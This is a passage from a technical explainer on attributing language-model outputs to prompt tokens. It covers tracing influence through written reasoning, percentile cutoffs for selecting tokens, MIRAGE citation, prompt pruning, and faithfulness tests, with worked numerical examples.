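| | "3 boxes" | "4 pens" | "gives away 2" | "3 × 4 = 12" | "12 − 2 = 10" |
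|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Weights into "12 − 2 = 10" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Weights into the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Total influence on the answer | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The sentence about boxes has no direct influence on the answer. It has two indirect routes, one through the multiplication alone and one through both calculations:

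0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.05 + 0.24 = 0.29.

The totals for the three prompt sentences add up to 1. Direct scores alone would suggest that "gives away 2" was the only prompt sentence that mattered.

One formula in the paper, as printed, covers only routes with at most one intermediate step, so the full sum above is the one to use. The printed formula would give the sentence about boxes a score of 0.05, and the three prompt scores would add up to 0.52.

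Walker and Ewetz compared five attribution methods with and without the graph, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they padded arithmetic problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." and counted how many of the original sentences received roughly equal shares of the attribution. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average across all 20. The measure rose from 0.19 to 0.44 for plain sentence removal on Qwen 3 4B, but fell slightly for Integrated Gradients on the two 8-billion-parameter models. More even scores raise the measure, and combining many routes may even out the scores whether or not the model used all the sentences equally.

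The deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences from the top of each ranking and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11 to 16 per cent, though some of the gains were tiny and the comparisons come in pairs that share the same deletions.

### What multiplying influences assumes

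CAGE treats influence like water flowing through pipes, much as attention rollout does between layers. Walker and Ewetz describe it as a simplified model of how influence spreads, not an account of the network's internal computation.

The main assumption is that a step passes on whatever influence it received. Suppose "Tom has 3 boxes" had mostly influenced the wording of the first calculation, while the answer depended only on the number 12. Multiplying the weights would still give that sentence credit for the answer.

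Scaling the weights to add up to 1 also gives a token that the model would have written anyway as much incoming influence as one that depended heavily on the prompt. It leaves no share for what the model learned in training. Setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that counted against a step.

Walker and Ewetz defend both choices on the grounds that, without them, products along long routes can grow out of control or keep changing sign. They also report that relaxing either rule consistently makes the results worse, but their figures are mixed. For sentence removal on Qwen 3 8B, dropping the scaling worsened the deletion score (lower is better) from 0.186 to 0.212. For attention combined with Integrated Gradients, it improved the score slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346.

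### Attribution to written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the term "thought attribution" for finding the parts of this working that influenced the answer. They tested AT2 on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, using questions about paragraphs and about opinions on global issues. AT2's scores identify the thoughts that an answer drew on, but not the parts of the prompt that led to those thoughts.

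In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B look up several facts in a long text, with and without written reasoning, and used AttnLRP to attribute the final answer. The reasoning received about 80 per cent of the attribution, rising to over 90 per cent as it grew longer. Without reasoning, 26 per cent of the prompt tokens containing the facts ranked in the top 10 per cent of prompt tokens by attribution, but when the model reasoned first, fewer than 10 per cent did. This ranking already excluded the model's own words, so excluding them was not enough to find the right part of the prompt.

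Their method, FlashTrace, works backwards in stages. It first attributes the answer to the prompt and the reasoning, then attributes the reasoning the same way, giving more weight to the parts that scored highly. Suppose the prompt gets 0.1 and the reasoning 0.9 in the first stage, and the prompt gets 0.4 in the second. The prompt's total is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The remaining 0.54 is still attributed to the reasoning, and a further stage could trace it back.

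FlashTrace handles a whole span of tokens at once, so it took under 20 seconds on a 5,000-token span, while the fastest earlier method took over 38 minutes. In Pan and colleagues' results, a version that traces every reasoning token separately is about 10 per cent better on the deletion test, although they say FlashTrace matches it. FlashTrace runs about 15 times faster than that version, so the difference seems acceptable.

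An example in *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why it can matter how many routes a method follows. A model that reads images and text answered a question about a picture of an officer, and the main evidence was the officer's cap. Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct influence, 51st by the strongest single route through the reasoning and 2nd by the sum of all routes. This sum is the same as CAGE's, except that it can weight longer routes differently. The example is one picture chosen to illustrate the problem, but the full method, which also adjusts the balance between image and text scores, improved the average deletion score by 18 per cent across six benchmarks.

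The same problem arises in conversations. If a customer gives an order number and the assistant later repeats it, single-pass attribution tends to stop at the assistant's message. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes a method that traces each of the assistant's messages back in turn. With two attention-based scoring methods, this improved recovery of the links between messages by 23 to 44 percentage points on one measure.

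### Making the reasoning part of the target

Another approach avoids tracing by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. In the pen example, "3 boxes" gets credit for its direct influence on "3 × 4 = 12" because that calculation is part of the target. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model twice on the same response, once with the real prompt and once with the prompt tokens being scored replaced by an end-of-text marker. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens.

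DeltaTrace works backwards through the network, like a gradient, but uses the average slope between the two runs. When two multiplied numbers both change, it splits the effect between them. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, so their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8. The value's share is its change times the average weight, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the weight's share is its change times the average value, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The two shares add up to the full rise of 1.6. The final token scores keep their signs and add up to the change in log-probability.

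On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks. The test suits DeltaTrace because it replaces tokens with the same marker DeltaTrace uses and measures the same log-probability that DeltaTrace divides among tokens. Attributing the whole response also measures something different from what CAGE measures. If half the model's reasoning is a digression, the prompt words that led to it get full credit, even if the digression had no effect on the answer.

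Liang and colleagues' results also weaken part of the case for FlashTrace. On tasks that require following a chain of variable assignments, Pan and colleagues found 51 to 75 per cent of the key tokens with FlashTrace and at most about 25 per cent with any older method. When Liang and colleagues tested the same methods on the same tasks, two older methods that do not trace back through the reasoning averaged 79 per cent, FlashTrace 77 per cent and DeltaTrace 88 per cent. Liang and colleagues allowed larger selections on two of the four tasks, but the older methods also outscored FlashTrace where both papers selected 10 per cent. The most likely reason is that Liang and colleagues ranked only tokens in the passage, so tokens from other parts of the prompt could not take the place of the evidence in the selection.

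### Influence between reasoning steps

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measure how much each sentence influences every later one. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence of the prompt or response at a time and records how the log-probability of each later sentence changes. A single run covers all the later sentences, so a 20-sentence prompt and an 80-sentence response take about 100 runs.

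Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets. It predicted the effects of removing sentences better than the closest earlier method in 19 of the 20 model-dataset pairs. Part of this lead probably comes from the test, which measures log-probabilities as AttriCoT does, whereas the earlier method measures KL divergence.

The scores also show that the models relied heavily on the prompt at the start of their reasoning, less after that, and more again from about the middle. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer, but they have not yet confirmed this. Leave-one-out scores may exaggerate the dip, because they can miss the influence of prompt facts that the reasoning has restated.

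High scores in reasoning text can fall on tokens with little meaning. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) finds many fillers among the top 5 per cent of tokens by absolute score. The most frequent was the token for an indent, and 29.5 per cent of its occurrences were in the top 5 per cent. These scores may be more than noise, since in one example changing the model's internal state at a high-scoring filler token shifted the model's output. The model may be carrying information at that position that is unrelated to the visible text, so highlighted reasoning can be hard to interpret even when the scores are right.

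### Fixed or rewritten reasoning

All these methods keep the response as the model wrote it. If we remove "He gives away 2 pens" from the prompt, the input still includes "12 − 2 = 10" from the model's working, so the model is still likely to answer 10. If it redid the working from the shortened prompt, it would probably answer 12. Tracing indirect routes gives the removed sentence credit, but it cannot show what the model would answer after redoing the working.

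Keeping the later text fixed can also make a reasoning step look more important than it is. Deleting "3 × 4 = 12" makes the next line, "12 − 2 = 10", much less probable. But if the model wrote a new continuation from that point, it would probably redo the multiplication and still reach 10.

*Thought Branches* (2025) measures the importance of a sentence in a model's reasoning by rewriting it. The model generates many continuations from just before the sentence, and the method keeps those whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the distribution of final answers in these continuations and the distribution with the original sentence in place. Removed ideas often reappear later in the text, which the paper calls resilience, so a stricter version of the measure requires the idea to be absent from all of the reasoning.

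Rewriting can change which steps look important. *Thought Anchors* (2025) applies rewriting to two reasoning models and finds that sentences that set out a plan or deal with uncertainty matter more than those that calculate or recall facts. This may be because a model can easily redo a calculation, while a different plan leads it to do different calculations.

Rewriting takes far more computation. With 100 rewrites for each of 100 sentences, the model has to generate 10,000 continuations, while AttriCoT needs about 100 scoring runs. Rewriting is suited to deciding whether to delete a sentence from a prompt, since that requires seeing what the model would write without it. Someone who wants to know where a figure in an existing report came from should keep the text fixed instead.

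## Choosing the influential tokens with percentile cutoffs

Software that highlights words, cites documents or shortens prompts needs a yes or no for each token, but an attribution method supplies a list of scores. A selection rule turns one into the other. The percentile cutoff keeps the tokens whose scores lie in the top k per cent of a stated set of scores. For n tokens, the number kept is

p = ⌈ (k / 100) × n ⌉,

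where the brackets mean rounding up. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, use this formula to shorten prompts. In their example, 35 per cent of an 11-token film review is 3.85 tokens, which rounds up to 4, and the review shrinks to "movie good liked much".

### Six rules on two prompts

Suppose two prompts have 20 tokens each. In the first, two tokens score 9.0 and 6.0 and the other eighteen score 0.1. In the second, the scores run from 0.905 to 1.095 in steps of 0.01, so no token stands out. The table shows how many tokens each of six common rules selects from each prompt.

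| Rule | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile: top 10 per cent of tokens | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed count: top 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed value: scores of at least 1 | 2 | 10 |
| At least 20 per cent of the highest score | 2 | 20 |
| At least the mean plus one standard deviation | 2 | 4 |
| Fewest tokens that hold 80 per cent of the total | 2 | 16 |

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. The first prompt's scores have a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 2.27, so the fifth rule keeps scores of at least 3.11. The second prompt's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.058, and four tokens reach the cutoff of 1.058.

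In both prompts, the top 10 per cent consists of two tokens. In the first, they account for 15.0 of the total attribution of 16.8, or 89 per cent. In the second, they account for 2.18 of 20, or 11 per cent, barely more than two average tokens would. Highlighting the selected tokens would make the attribution look equally concentrated in both prompts. Stating their share of the total next to the selection would prevent this misreading.

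Real scores can be anywhere between these extremes. *TAME* (2026) scores the tokens of a fine-tuning dataset to find the ones that make a model misbehave after training. For a Llama model, the top 1 per cent of 409,330 tokens held 9.6 per cent of the attribution, the top 5 per cent held 32.4 per cent and the top 10 per cent held 50.5 per cent. A cutoff at the top 10 per cent would therefore leave out almost half of the attribution. The same calculation works for the tokens in a prompt.

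The main advantage of a percentile cutoff is that it depends only on the ranking. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes nothing, so the same rule works for gradient norms, attention weights and log-probabilities. A fixed cutoff makes sense only when the scores have meaningful units, as leave-one-out scores do because they are changes in log-probability. A cutoff of 0.5 would be meaningless for AT2's scores, which lack such units. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues display AT2's scores, they show the sources that score above 20 per cent of the maximum, along with some neighbouring tokens for readability. That rule would highlight the entire second prompt, so the reader could at least see that no token stands out.

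A percentile cutoff also selects more tokens from a longer input. The top 5 per cent is 2 tokens in a 40-token question and 2,000 tokens in a 40,000-token report. Nearly all of those 2,000 tokens are irrelevant if the answer depends on one date in the report, but 2,000 may be too few if the answer is a summary that draws on every page. A fixed count doesn't grow with the input, so three tokens may be enough for a date but not for a summary.

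### What "top 5 per cent" leaves open

We can apply a percentage cutoff within each prompt or to the pooled scores from all prompts. If we take the top 5 per cent within each of the two prompts, we select one token from each. If we take the top 5 per cent of all 40 scores, we select two tokens, both from the first prompt. If we take the top 50 per cent of the pooled scores, we select two tokens from the first prompt and eighteen from the second. *On-Policy Visual Evidence Distillation* (2026) uses both approaches. For a chart, it pools 226,726 tokens from 632 trajectories (records of a model working through a task), and the top 20 per cent of tokens account for 97.6 per cent of the total impact. To train the model, it selects high-impact tokens within each trajectory.

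Pooling scores across a dataset finds the largest scores overall, but it requires scores that are comparable between texts. Gradients of a log-probability shrink when the model is confident, so a pooled cutoff would select more tokens from texts where the model was unsure. Applying the cutoff within each text avoids this problem, but it selects the same percentage of tokens from every text, even when none of them had much influence.

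Tokens can be ranked by signed or absolute score, and the choice affects which ones pass the cutoff. Suppose four tokens score 5, −4, 1 and 0.5. The top half is 5 and 1 by signed score, and 5 and −4 by absolute score. Signed selection hides evidence against the output. In the earlier case of the travel itinerary without commas, the word "commas" had a clearly negative score in the larger model, so it would not reach the top 5 per cent. Absolute selection includes it, but highlights it in the same colour as words with positive scores. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) points out that earlier methods for choosing the number of tokens from the scores do not explicitly account for negative ones. Separate cutoffs for positive and negative scores would keep both kinds of evidence and distinguish between them.

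In the first prompt, eighteen tokens tie for third place. A rule that keeps exactly three tokens must pick one of them arbitrarily, while a rule that keeps every score at least as high as the third-highest selects all 20 tokens. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) breaks ties in favour of the earlier token, which is arbitrary but gives the same result every time. Gradient scores seldom tie exactly, but ContextCite scores often do because LASSO sets most weights to zero. A percentile cutoff can then fill its quota with sentences whose scores are zero.

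**Excluded tokens.** Arora and colleagues exclude the beginning-of-text token. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, most of a neuron's input attribution went to this token. They suspect this is related to attention sinks. *XU-RS* (2026), which studies the uncertainty of models answering multiple-choice questions, scores only tokens that contain a letter or digit and belong to the question or answer options. Excluding tokens also changes the number of tokens the percentage applies to. If 60 of a prompt's 200 tokens are punctuation and formatting, the top 5 per cent is 10 tokens when counting them and 7 when excluding them.

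ELIA's published example shows why exclusions matter. The model had written about the capital of France, and the tokens with high peak scores included a full stop (0.32), "of" (0.27) and "The" (0.23). All three had passed a cutoff of 0.16, so the automatic check by Eidt and Feldhus marked as verified the statement that they were significant. A reader could easily take "significant" to mean more than a score above 0.16, which is all it means here.

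**Tokens or words.** A long word may consist of several tokens. Mihaila gives each word the highest score among its tokens. Adding the scores instead would favour long words. Taking a percentage of words rather than tokens also changes the size of the selection.

The tokens a cutoff selects also depend on the choice of target. In the translation example, the top 25 per cent of the four English words is "dog" when the target is the whole answer and "black" when the target is "noir".

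### MIRAGE: selecting on both sides

Systems that answer from retrieved documents need to select twice. They have to decide which words of the answer need a citation and which words of the documents those words came from. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this with a method named MIRAGE. It extends a framework from *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023), which looks for translated words that depend on earlier sentences, such as a feminine noun that depends on "she". MIRAGE works as follows:

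1. For each answer token, compute the model's predicted distribution twice, with and without the documents in the prompt. The question and the answer so far stay in place both times. The KL divergence between the two distributions is the token's sensitivity to the documents.
2. Keep the answer tokens whose sensitivity reaches a threshold. The default threshold is the mean sensitivity plus one standard deviation.
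3. For each token kept, find the token the model would have written without the documents. The target is the probability of the actual token minus the probability of this alternative, both computed with the documents present.
4. Compute the gradient of the target and take its norm at every document token.
5. Keep the document tokens with the top 3 scores, or those in the top 5 per cent.
6. Cite the documents that contain them. A sentence cites every document that any of its tokens cites.

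Suppose the answer is "The museum opened in 1987", with one token per word, and the sensitivities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0. Their mean is 0.7 and their standard deviation is 1.15, so the threshold is 1.85 and only "1987" exceeds it. Without the documents, the model would have written "1990", so MIRAGE scores the document tokens by how much they favoured "1987" over "1990". If the three highest-scoring tokens are all in the second document, MIRAGE adds a citation to that document to the sentence.

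The first selection also saves computation, because MIRAGE needs only two forward runs and then one backward pass for each answer token it keeps. The formula in step 3 needs an exception for when the documents raise the probability of a token that the model would have written anyway. The actual token and the alternative are then the same, so the target is zero for every input and all the document tokens tie.

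Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgments of whether a document supported an answer, using 1,144 examples in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. They tried the default threshold for answer tokens and one calibrated on 142 other human-labeled examples. The table shows the percentage agreement.

| Document tokens kept | Default threshold | Calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
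| Top 3 | 79.0 | 84.8 |
| Top 5 per cent | 83.4 | 86.7 |

For comparison, a separate model with 11 billion parameters, trained to judge whether one text implies another, agreed with people 68.0 per cent of the time, or 84.2 per cent after machine translation into English. With the default threshold, MIRAGE's agreement was about equally high for cutoffs between 3 and 20 per cent. Qi and colleagues conclude that users can choose the cutoff without tuning it.

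A second test used long answers to everyday questions. It had no human labels, so the same 11-billion-parameter model judged the citations. Precision is the share of citations that were correct, and recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations.

| Model | Citation method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | The model's own citations | 41.4 | 24.3 |
| | MIRAGE, top 3 | 38.3 | 46.2 |
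| | MIRAGE, top 5 per cent | 44.7 | 46.5 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | The model's own citations | 37.9 | 19.8 |
| | MIRAGE, top 3 | 21.8 | 29.6 |
| | MIRAGE, top 5 per cent | 26.2 | 29.1 |

These results are odd if "top 5 per cent" means 5 per cent of the tokens. In any context of more than 60 tokens, that selection includes the top three tokens and others, so it can only add citations. Extra citations would normally lower precision, yet precision rose for both models. A 20 per cent cutoff should also select tokens from nearly every document, so the stable agreement is surprising. The figures would make more sense if the method kept tokens whose scores were in the top 5 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest scores, because that rule usually keeps very few tokens.

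The difference matters because Qi and colleagues recommend the percentage as an adaptive rule for scores with a large spread. A cutoff on the range of scores adapts to that spread, but a percentage of tokens adapts only to the length of the context.

MIRAGE can leave a sentence without a citation when none of the sentence's tokens pass the first threshold. In one case, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. A retrieved document said that entering the code stops a siren that has already gone off. Zephyr's own citation and the judging model both pointed to this document, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success, since the document does not support the sentence. But MIRAGE measures influence rather than support, and Zephyr may have based the sentence on the document and gotten it wrong. The citation may be missing because Zephyr didn't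 use the document, or because the sentence's tokens were less sensitive to the documents than other tokens in the answer.

### Highlighting for a reader

ADAG has a language model describe a cluster of neurons from texts in which some tokens are marked with double braces, and it uses a cutoff score to choose those tokens. Arora and colleagues compared two ways of setting the cutoff. The first uses the k-th highest score in the whole dataset. The second, from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), uses the highest percentile from a fixed list at which at least k different pieces of text are highlighted.

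Suppose the percentile cutoffs are 99.9, 99 and 95, and there are 1,000 scores. The top 0.1 per cent is one token, "Dallas". With k = 1, the rule stops there. With k = 2, it moves to the top 1 per cent, which is ten tokens. If all ten are occurrences of "Dallas", they count as one piece of text, and the rule moves to the top 5 per cent. A plain count would have stopped at two occurrences of "Dallas", which give the describer no more information than one occurrence.

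Arora and colleagues tried both rules with k set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The quantile rule with k = 1 produced the descriptions that best helped another model predict the scores. Generating 20 candidate descriptions instead of 5 and keeping the best one also helped substantially. The same cutoff may not be the best for finding the tokens that matter most, because the comparison tested which cutoff helps a language model write a good description.

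### Deleting the low scorers

FrugalPrompt deletes the tokens below the cutoff, so that the user pays for a shorter prompt. Raiyan and colleagues score the tokens with BERT, a small model with 110 million parameters, using two methods. One of them, GlobEnc, combines attention rollout with the size of the value vectors. The remaining tokens keep their original order and go to a much larger model.

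They also give an upper bound on the harm. Let harm(D) be the increase in the model's loss when we delete the set of tokens D, and let s(i) be the score of token i. They make two assumptions:

- Deleting token i alone causes harm of at most C × s(i), for some constant C.
- Having already deleted one token increases the harm of deleting another by at most a constant γ.

Now delete q tokens one after another. The first causes harm of at most C times its score. The second can cause an extra γ because one token has already gone, the third an extra 2γ, and so on up to (q − 1)γ. Adding these up gives

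harm(D) ≤ C Σ s(i) + γ q(q − 1)/2,

where the sum runs over the deleted tokens. The second term depends only on how many tokens we delete, and deleting the lowest scorers makes the first as small as possible. Percentile selection is therefore the best rule as far as this bound is concerned. The bound also suggests why heavy deletion goes wrong. Cutting a 100-token prompt to 80 tokens leaves 190 pairs of deleted tokens, and cutting it to 50 leaves 1,225.

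γ can make the bound very loose. In the earlier example of a document that states a fact twice, deleting either sentence alone causes no harm, but deleting both causes harm of 1, so γ must be at least 1. For 20 deletions, the bound is then at least 190, although the harm in this example cannot exceed 1. Redundancy here makes deleting both sentences more harmful than the two separate deletions added together. Raiyan and colleagues instead treat redundancy as the harmless case, in which deleting two tokens may hurt less than that sum. The harmless case actually occurs when the model needs both sentences, because after one is deleted, deleting the other does no further damage.

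Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is conditional. They did not estimate C or γ, or check that BERT's scores reflect what the larger models need. Their experiments are more informative than the guarantee. The table shows results for Llama-3 8B with GlobEnc scores, and the last column gives the share of maths problems solved at the first attempt.

| Share of tokens kept | Sentiment accuracy | Question-answering accuracy | Maths problems solved |
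|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.949 | 0.813 | 0.786 |
| 80% | 0.942 | 0.798 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.942 | 0.754 | 0.243 |
| 50% | 0.921 | 0.716 | 0.146 |

Deleting a fifth of the tokens barely affected the sentiment task but made the model fail more than a third of the maths problems it had solved before. Raiyan and colleagues suggest that maths depends on numbers and logical connectors, and that losing one of them breaks the whole chain of reasoning. For example, the model can solve a word problem about pens without "how" but not without "4".

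The good sentiment results are weak evidence that the scores identify influential tokens. With o3-mini, keeping a random 80 per cent of the tokens gave an accuracy of 0.951, compared with 0.955 for the full text. Film reviews probably repeat their verdict often enough that it stays clear after almost any deletion of that size. The maths results are a better test of the ranking. On those problems, o3-mini's accuracy was 0.961 with the full text, 0.724 with the top 80 per cent of tokens, 0.373 with a random 80 per cent and 0.040 with the bottom 80 per cent. The scores are clearly informative, but removing the lowest-scoring fifth of the tokens still reduced accuracy.

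The effect of keeping a given percentage of tokens also depends on how they are ranked. With 80 per cent of the tokens kept, Llama-3 8B solved between 50 and 74 per cent of the maths problems, depending on which of four ranking methods was used. GlobEnc did worst, although it was usually the best of the four on question answering. Raiyan and colleagues conclude that the percentage should depend on the task, and they advise against using the method on prompts where every instruction counts, because it can delete words such as "not".

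### Pruning whole passages

Removing whole passages avoids broken sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with AT2 on HotpotQA, a dataset where each question comes with several passages, two of which are needed to answer it. They scored the passages, kept only the highest-scoring ones and had the model answer again. On 4,000 questions, this improved the answers and worked better than pruning with averaged attention or with a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations. Scoring with AT2 is fast, so almost all of the added time is spent generating the second answer.

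This rule keeps a fixed number of passages, which suits a dataset where the number of useful passages is known. The models did even better when they received only the two correct passages, so the attribution did not always find them. One likely reason is that AT2 finds the passages the model used, so an irrelevant passage that misled the model the first time should score highly and be kept. Keeping a few more passages than the answer needs gives the correct ones a better chance of being included.

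*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) prunes by sentence, using the framework that MIRAGE extends. It selects influential tokens and keeps every sentence that contains at least one. This rule favours long sentences. With 5 per cent of tokens selected at random, a 5-token sentence would have a 23 per cent chance of containing at least one, a 20-token sentence 64 per cent and a 40-token sentence 87 per cent. Ranking sentences by their average score would reduce this bias but would penalise a long sentence with only one crucial word.

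### Matching the length of human annotations

Researchers who compare attributions with the words people have marked as important need to select a similar number of tokens. Mihaila makes such a comparison in a study of ExpNet, a small network that learns from these annotations to predict important words from BERT's attention weights. ExpNet marks every token it gives a probability above 0.5. The other methods mark a fixed number of tokens equal to the average number of annotated words in the training data, which was 3 for film reviews, 9 for hateful posts and 15 for CoLA, a set of ungrammatical sentences.

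On CoLA, the cutoff seems to have determined the result. With a cutoff of 15 tokens, the twelve established methods found 88 to 100 per cent of the words that people had marked, but only about 21 per cent of the words they selected were among those marked. This implies that people marked at most about three words per sentence, since 21 per cent of 15 is about three. The cutoff came from the training sentences, which a language model had annotated, while people annotated the test sentences. The twelve methods therefore selected nearly every word, and their F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were all between 0.32 and 0.36.

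ExpNet scored 0.468 on CoLA, which the paper presents as a 31 per cent improvement over the next-best method. Part of the gap must come from the cutoff, because some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on the same sentences when the measure used only the ranking.

Two methods also appear to agree more when each selects more tokens. If each picks 2 of 20 tokens at random, their selections overlap by 10 per cent on average, and if each picks 15, they overlap by 75 per cent. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) finds this effect in practice and sets the number of tokens separately for each list of scores. The refined version in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences* selects a token if its score is higher than its neighbours' and above the average. With scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, three tokens are above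 the average of 0.45, but the rule selects only those scoring 0.9 and 0.7, because 0.8 is next to 0.9. This suits phrases in which the attribution is spread across neighbouring tokens, but it would miss one of two adjacent words that matter for different reasons.

### A cutoff always selects something

A percentile cutoff selects the same number of tokens whether the prompt determined the output or had no effect on it. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" from memory and ignores a 200-token document. The document's tokens will all have small scores, but the top 5 per cent will still contain ten tokens. *VISTA* (2026) replaces the scores with percentile ranks, where 100 marks the most important token, so every prompt has a token near 100. In the two invented prompts, the tokens with scores of 9.0 and 1.095 would get the same rank.

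Some systems build in this assumption deliberately. When no token passes its threshold, ExpNet marks the highest-scoring one anyway, because Mihaila assumes that every prediction has some supporting evidence. That assumption is reasonable for a short film review, but not for a retrieved document, which the model may not have needed.

A threshold of the mean plus one standard deviation doesn't solve the problem, because it falls along with the scores. If the sensitivities in the museum example were 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05, the threshold would be about 0.035. "1987" would pass again, even though the documents had hardly changed the prediction. The rule selects no tokens only when the scores are unusual, such as 0, 1 and 1.

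The boundary can also be arbitrary. In the second prompt, the last token selected scores 1.085 and the first one left out scores 1.075. If each score has a random error of 0.05, which is plausible for a method that samples its ablations, a second run could easily select different tokens. Repeating the attribution and counting how often each token is selected would show whether this happens.

One remedy is to require a minimum score, in meaningful units, before applying the percentile cutoff. With leave-one-out, for example, we could consider only tokens whose removal at least halves the probability of the output, and then keep the top 5 per cent of those. If no token passes, we select none. The minimum has to suit the method, though. Leave-one-out gives zero to a fact that appears twice, because removing one copy leaves the other in place.

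Another approach is to compare the selected tokens with random ones, as *XU-RS* does. It sets the embedding of the top-ranked token to zero and measures the change in the target. It then does the same for 20 random eligible tokens, one at a time, and subtracts their average effect. A positive difference for one prompt is weak evidence, because a token picked at random would often beat the average too. Beating all 20 is stronger evidence, since a token no different from the others would do so only about once in 21 tries. The random tokens may still differ from the top one in meaning and position, so a method could score well merely by preferring nouns to articles.

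## Testing whether the scores are right

An attribution is faithful if its scores match what the model relied on, and plausible if it looks convincing to people. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert et al., 2021) cites research on film-review classifiers that had learned to mostly ignore the text whenever a review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Highlighting "dull" in such a review would be plausible but unfaithful, while highlighting the rating would be faithful and would alert an engineer that the classifier was using little else in the review.

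People can judge plausibility by looking at the highlighting. Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, because they can't directly see what a model relied on. They remove high-scoring text and see how the output changes, or they plant a clue that the model has to use and check whether the attribution method finds it.

### The main removal tests

Suppose a document has four sentences, A, B, C and D. The model gives its answer a probability of 0.8 if A and B are both present, 0.4 if only one of them is, and 0.05 if neither is. C and D make no difference. Method 1 gives A, B, C and D scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0. Method 2 gives them 2, 1, 4 and 0, so it wrongly ranks C first.

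The deletion test removes the sentences one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. The insertion test starts with none of them and restores them in the same order. The table shows the probability of the answer at each stage.

| Sentences removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, deletion | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Method 2, deletion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
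| Method 1, insertion | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Method 2, insertion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion. The usual summary is the area under each curve.

ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, uses two measures for a selected piece of text:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the selection)

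sufficiency = p(full text) − p(selection alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the text the model relies on should greatly lower the probability of its original prediction. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because keeping only that text should leave the probability almost unchanged.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two other measures to evaluate AT2. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the k highest-scoring sources:

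top-k drop = log p(full text) − log p(text without the top k).

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole list of scores. Researchers remove random sets of sources and use the sum of the remaining sources' scores to predict how probable the answer will be. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. For example, three random ablations might leave sources A and B, A and C, and C and D, with actual probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05. Method 1's scores add up to 6, 5 and 1, which is the right order. Method 2's add up to 3, 6 and 4, which ranks the most probable case last.

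| Test | Better if | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, area under the curve | Lower | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Insertion, area under the curve | Higher | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top two | Higher | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Sufficiency of the top two | Lower | 0 | 0.40 |
| Top-2 drop | Higher | 2.77 | 0.69 |
| LDS | Higher | 1 | −0.5 |

Papers differ in what they call these measures and in whether high or low scores are good. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) calls its versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency "disruption" and "recovery". *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reverses ERASER's direction for both measures. Its sufficiency score measures how much of the output survives, so high values are good, and low comprehensiveness is good.

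An insertion test can also duplicate a deletion test by accident. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a paper on detecting dementia, defines the deletion effect as the fall in probability after masking the selected tokens, and the insertion effect as the rise after restoring them. If the other tokens stay in place throughout, the two effects are equal. The insertion test adds information only if the unselected tokens are also missing at the start.

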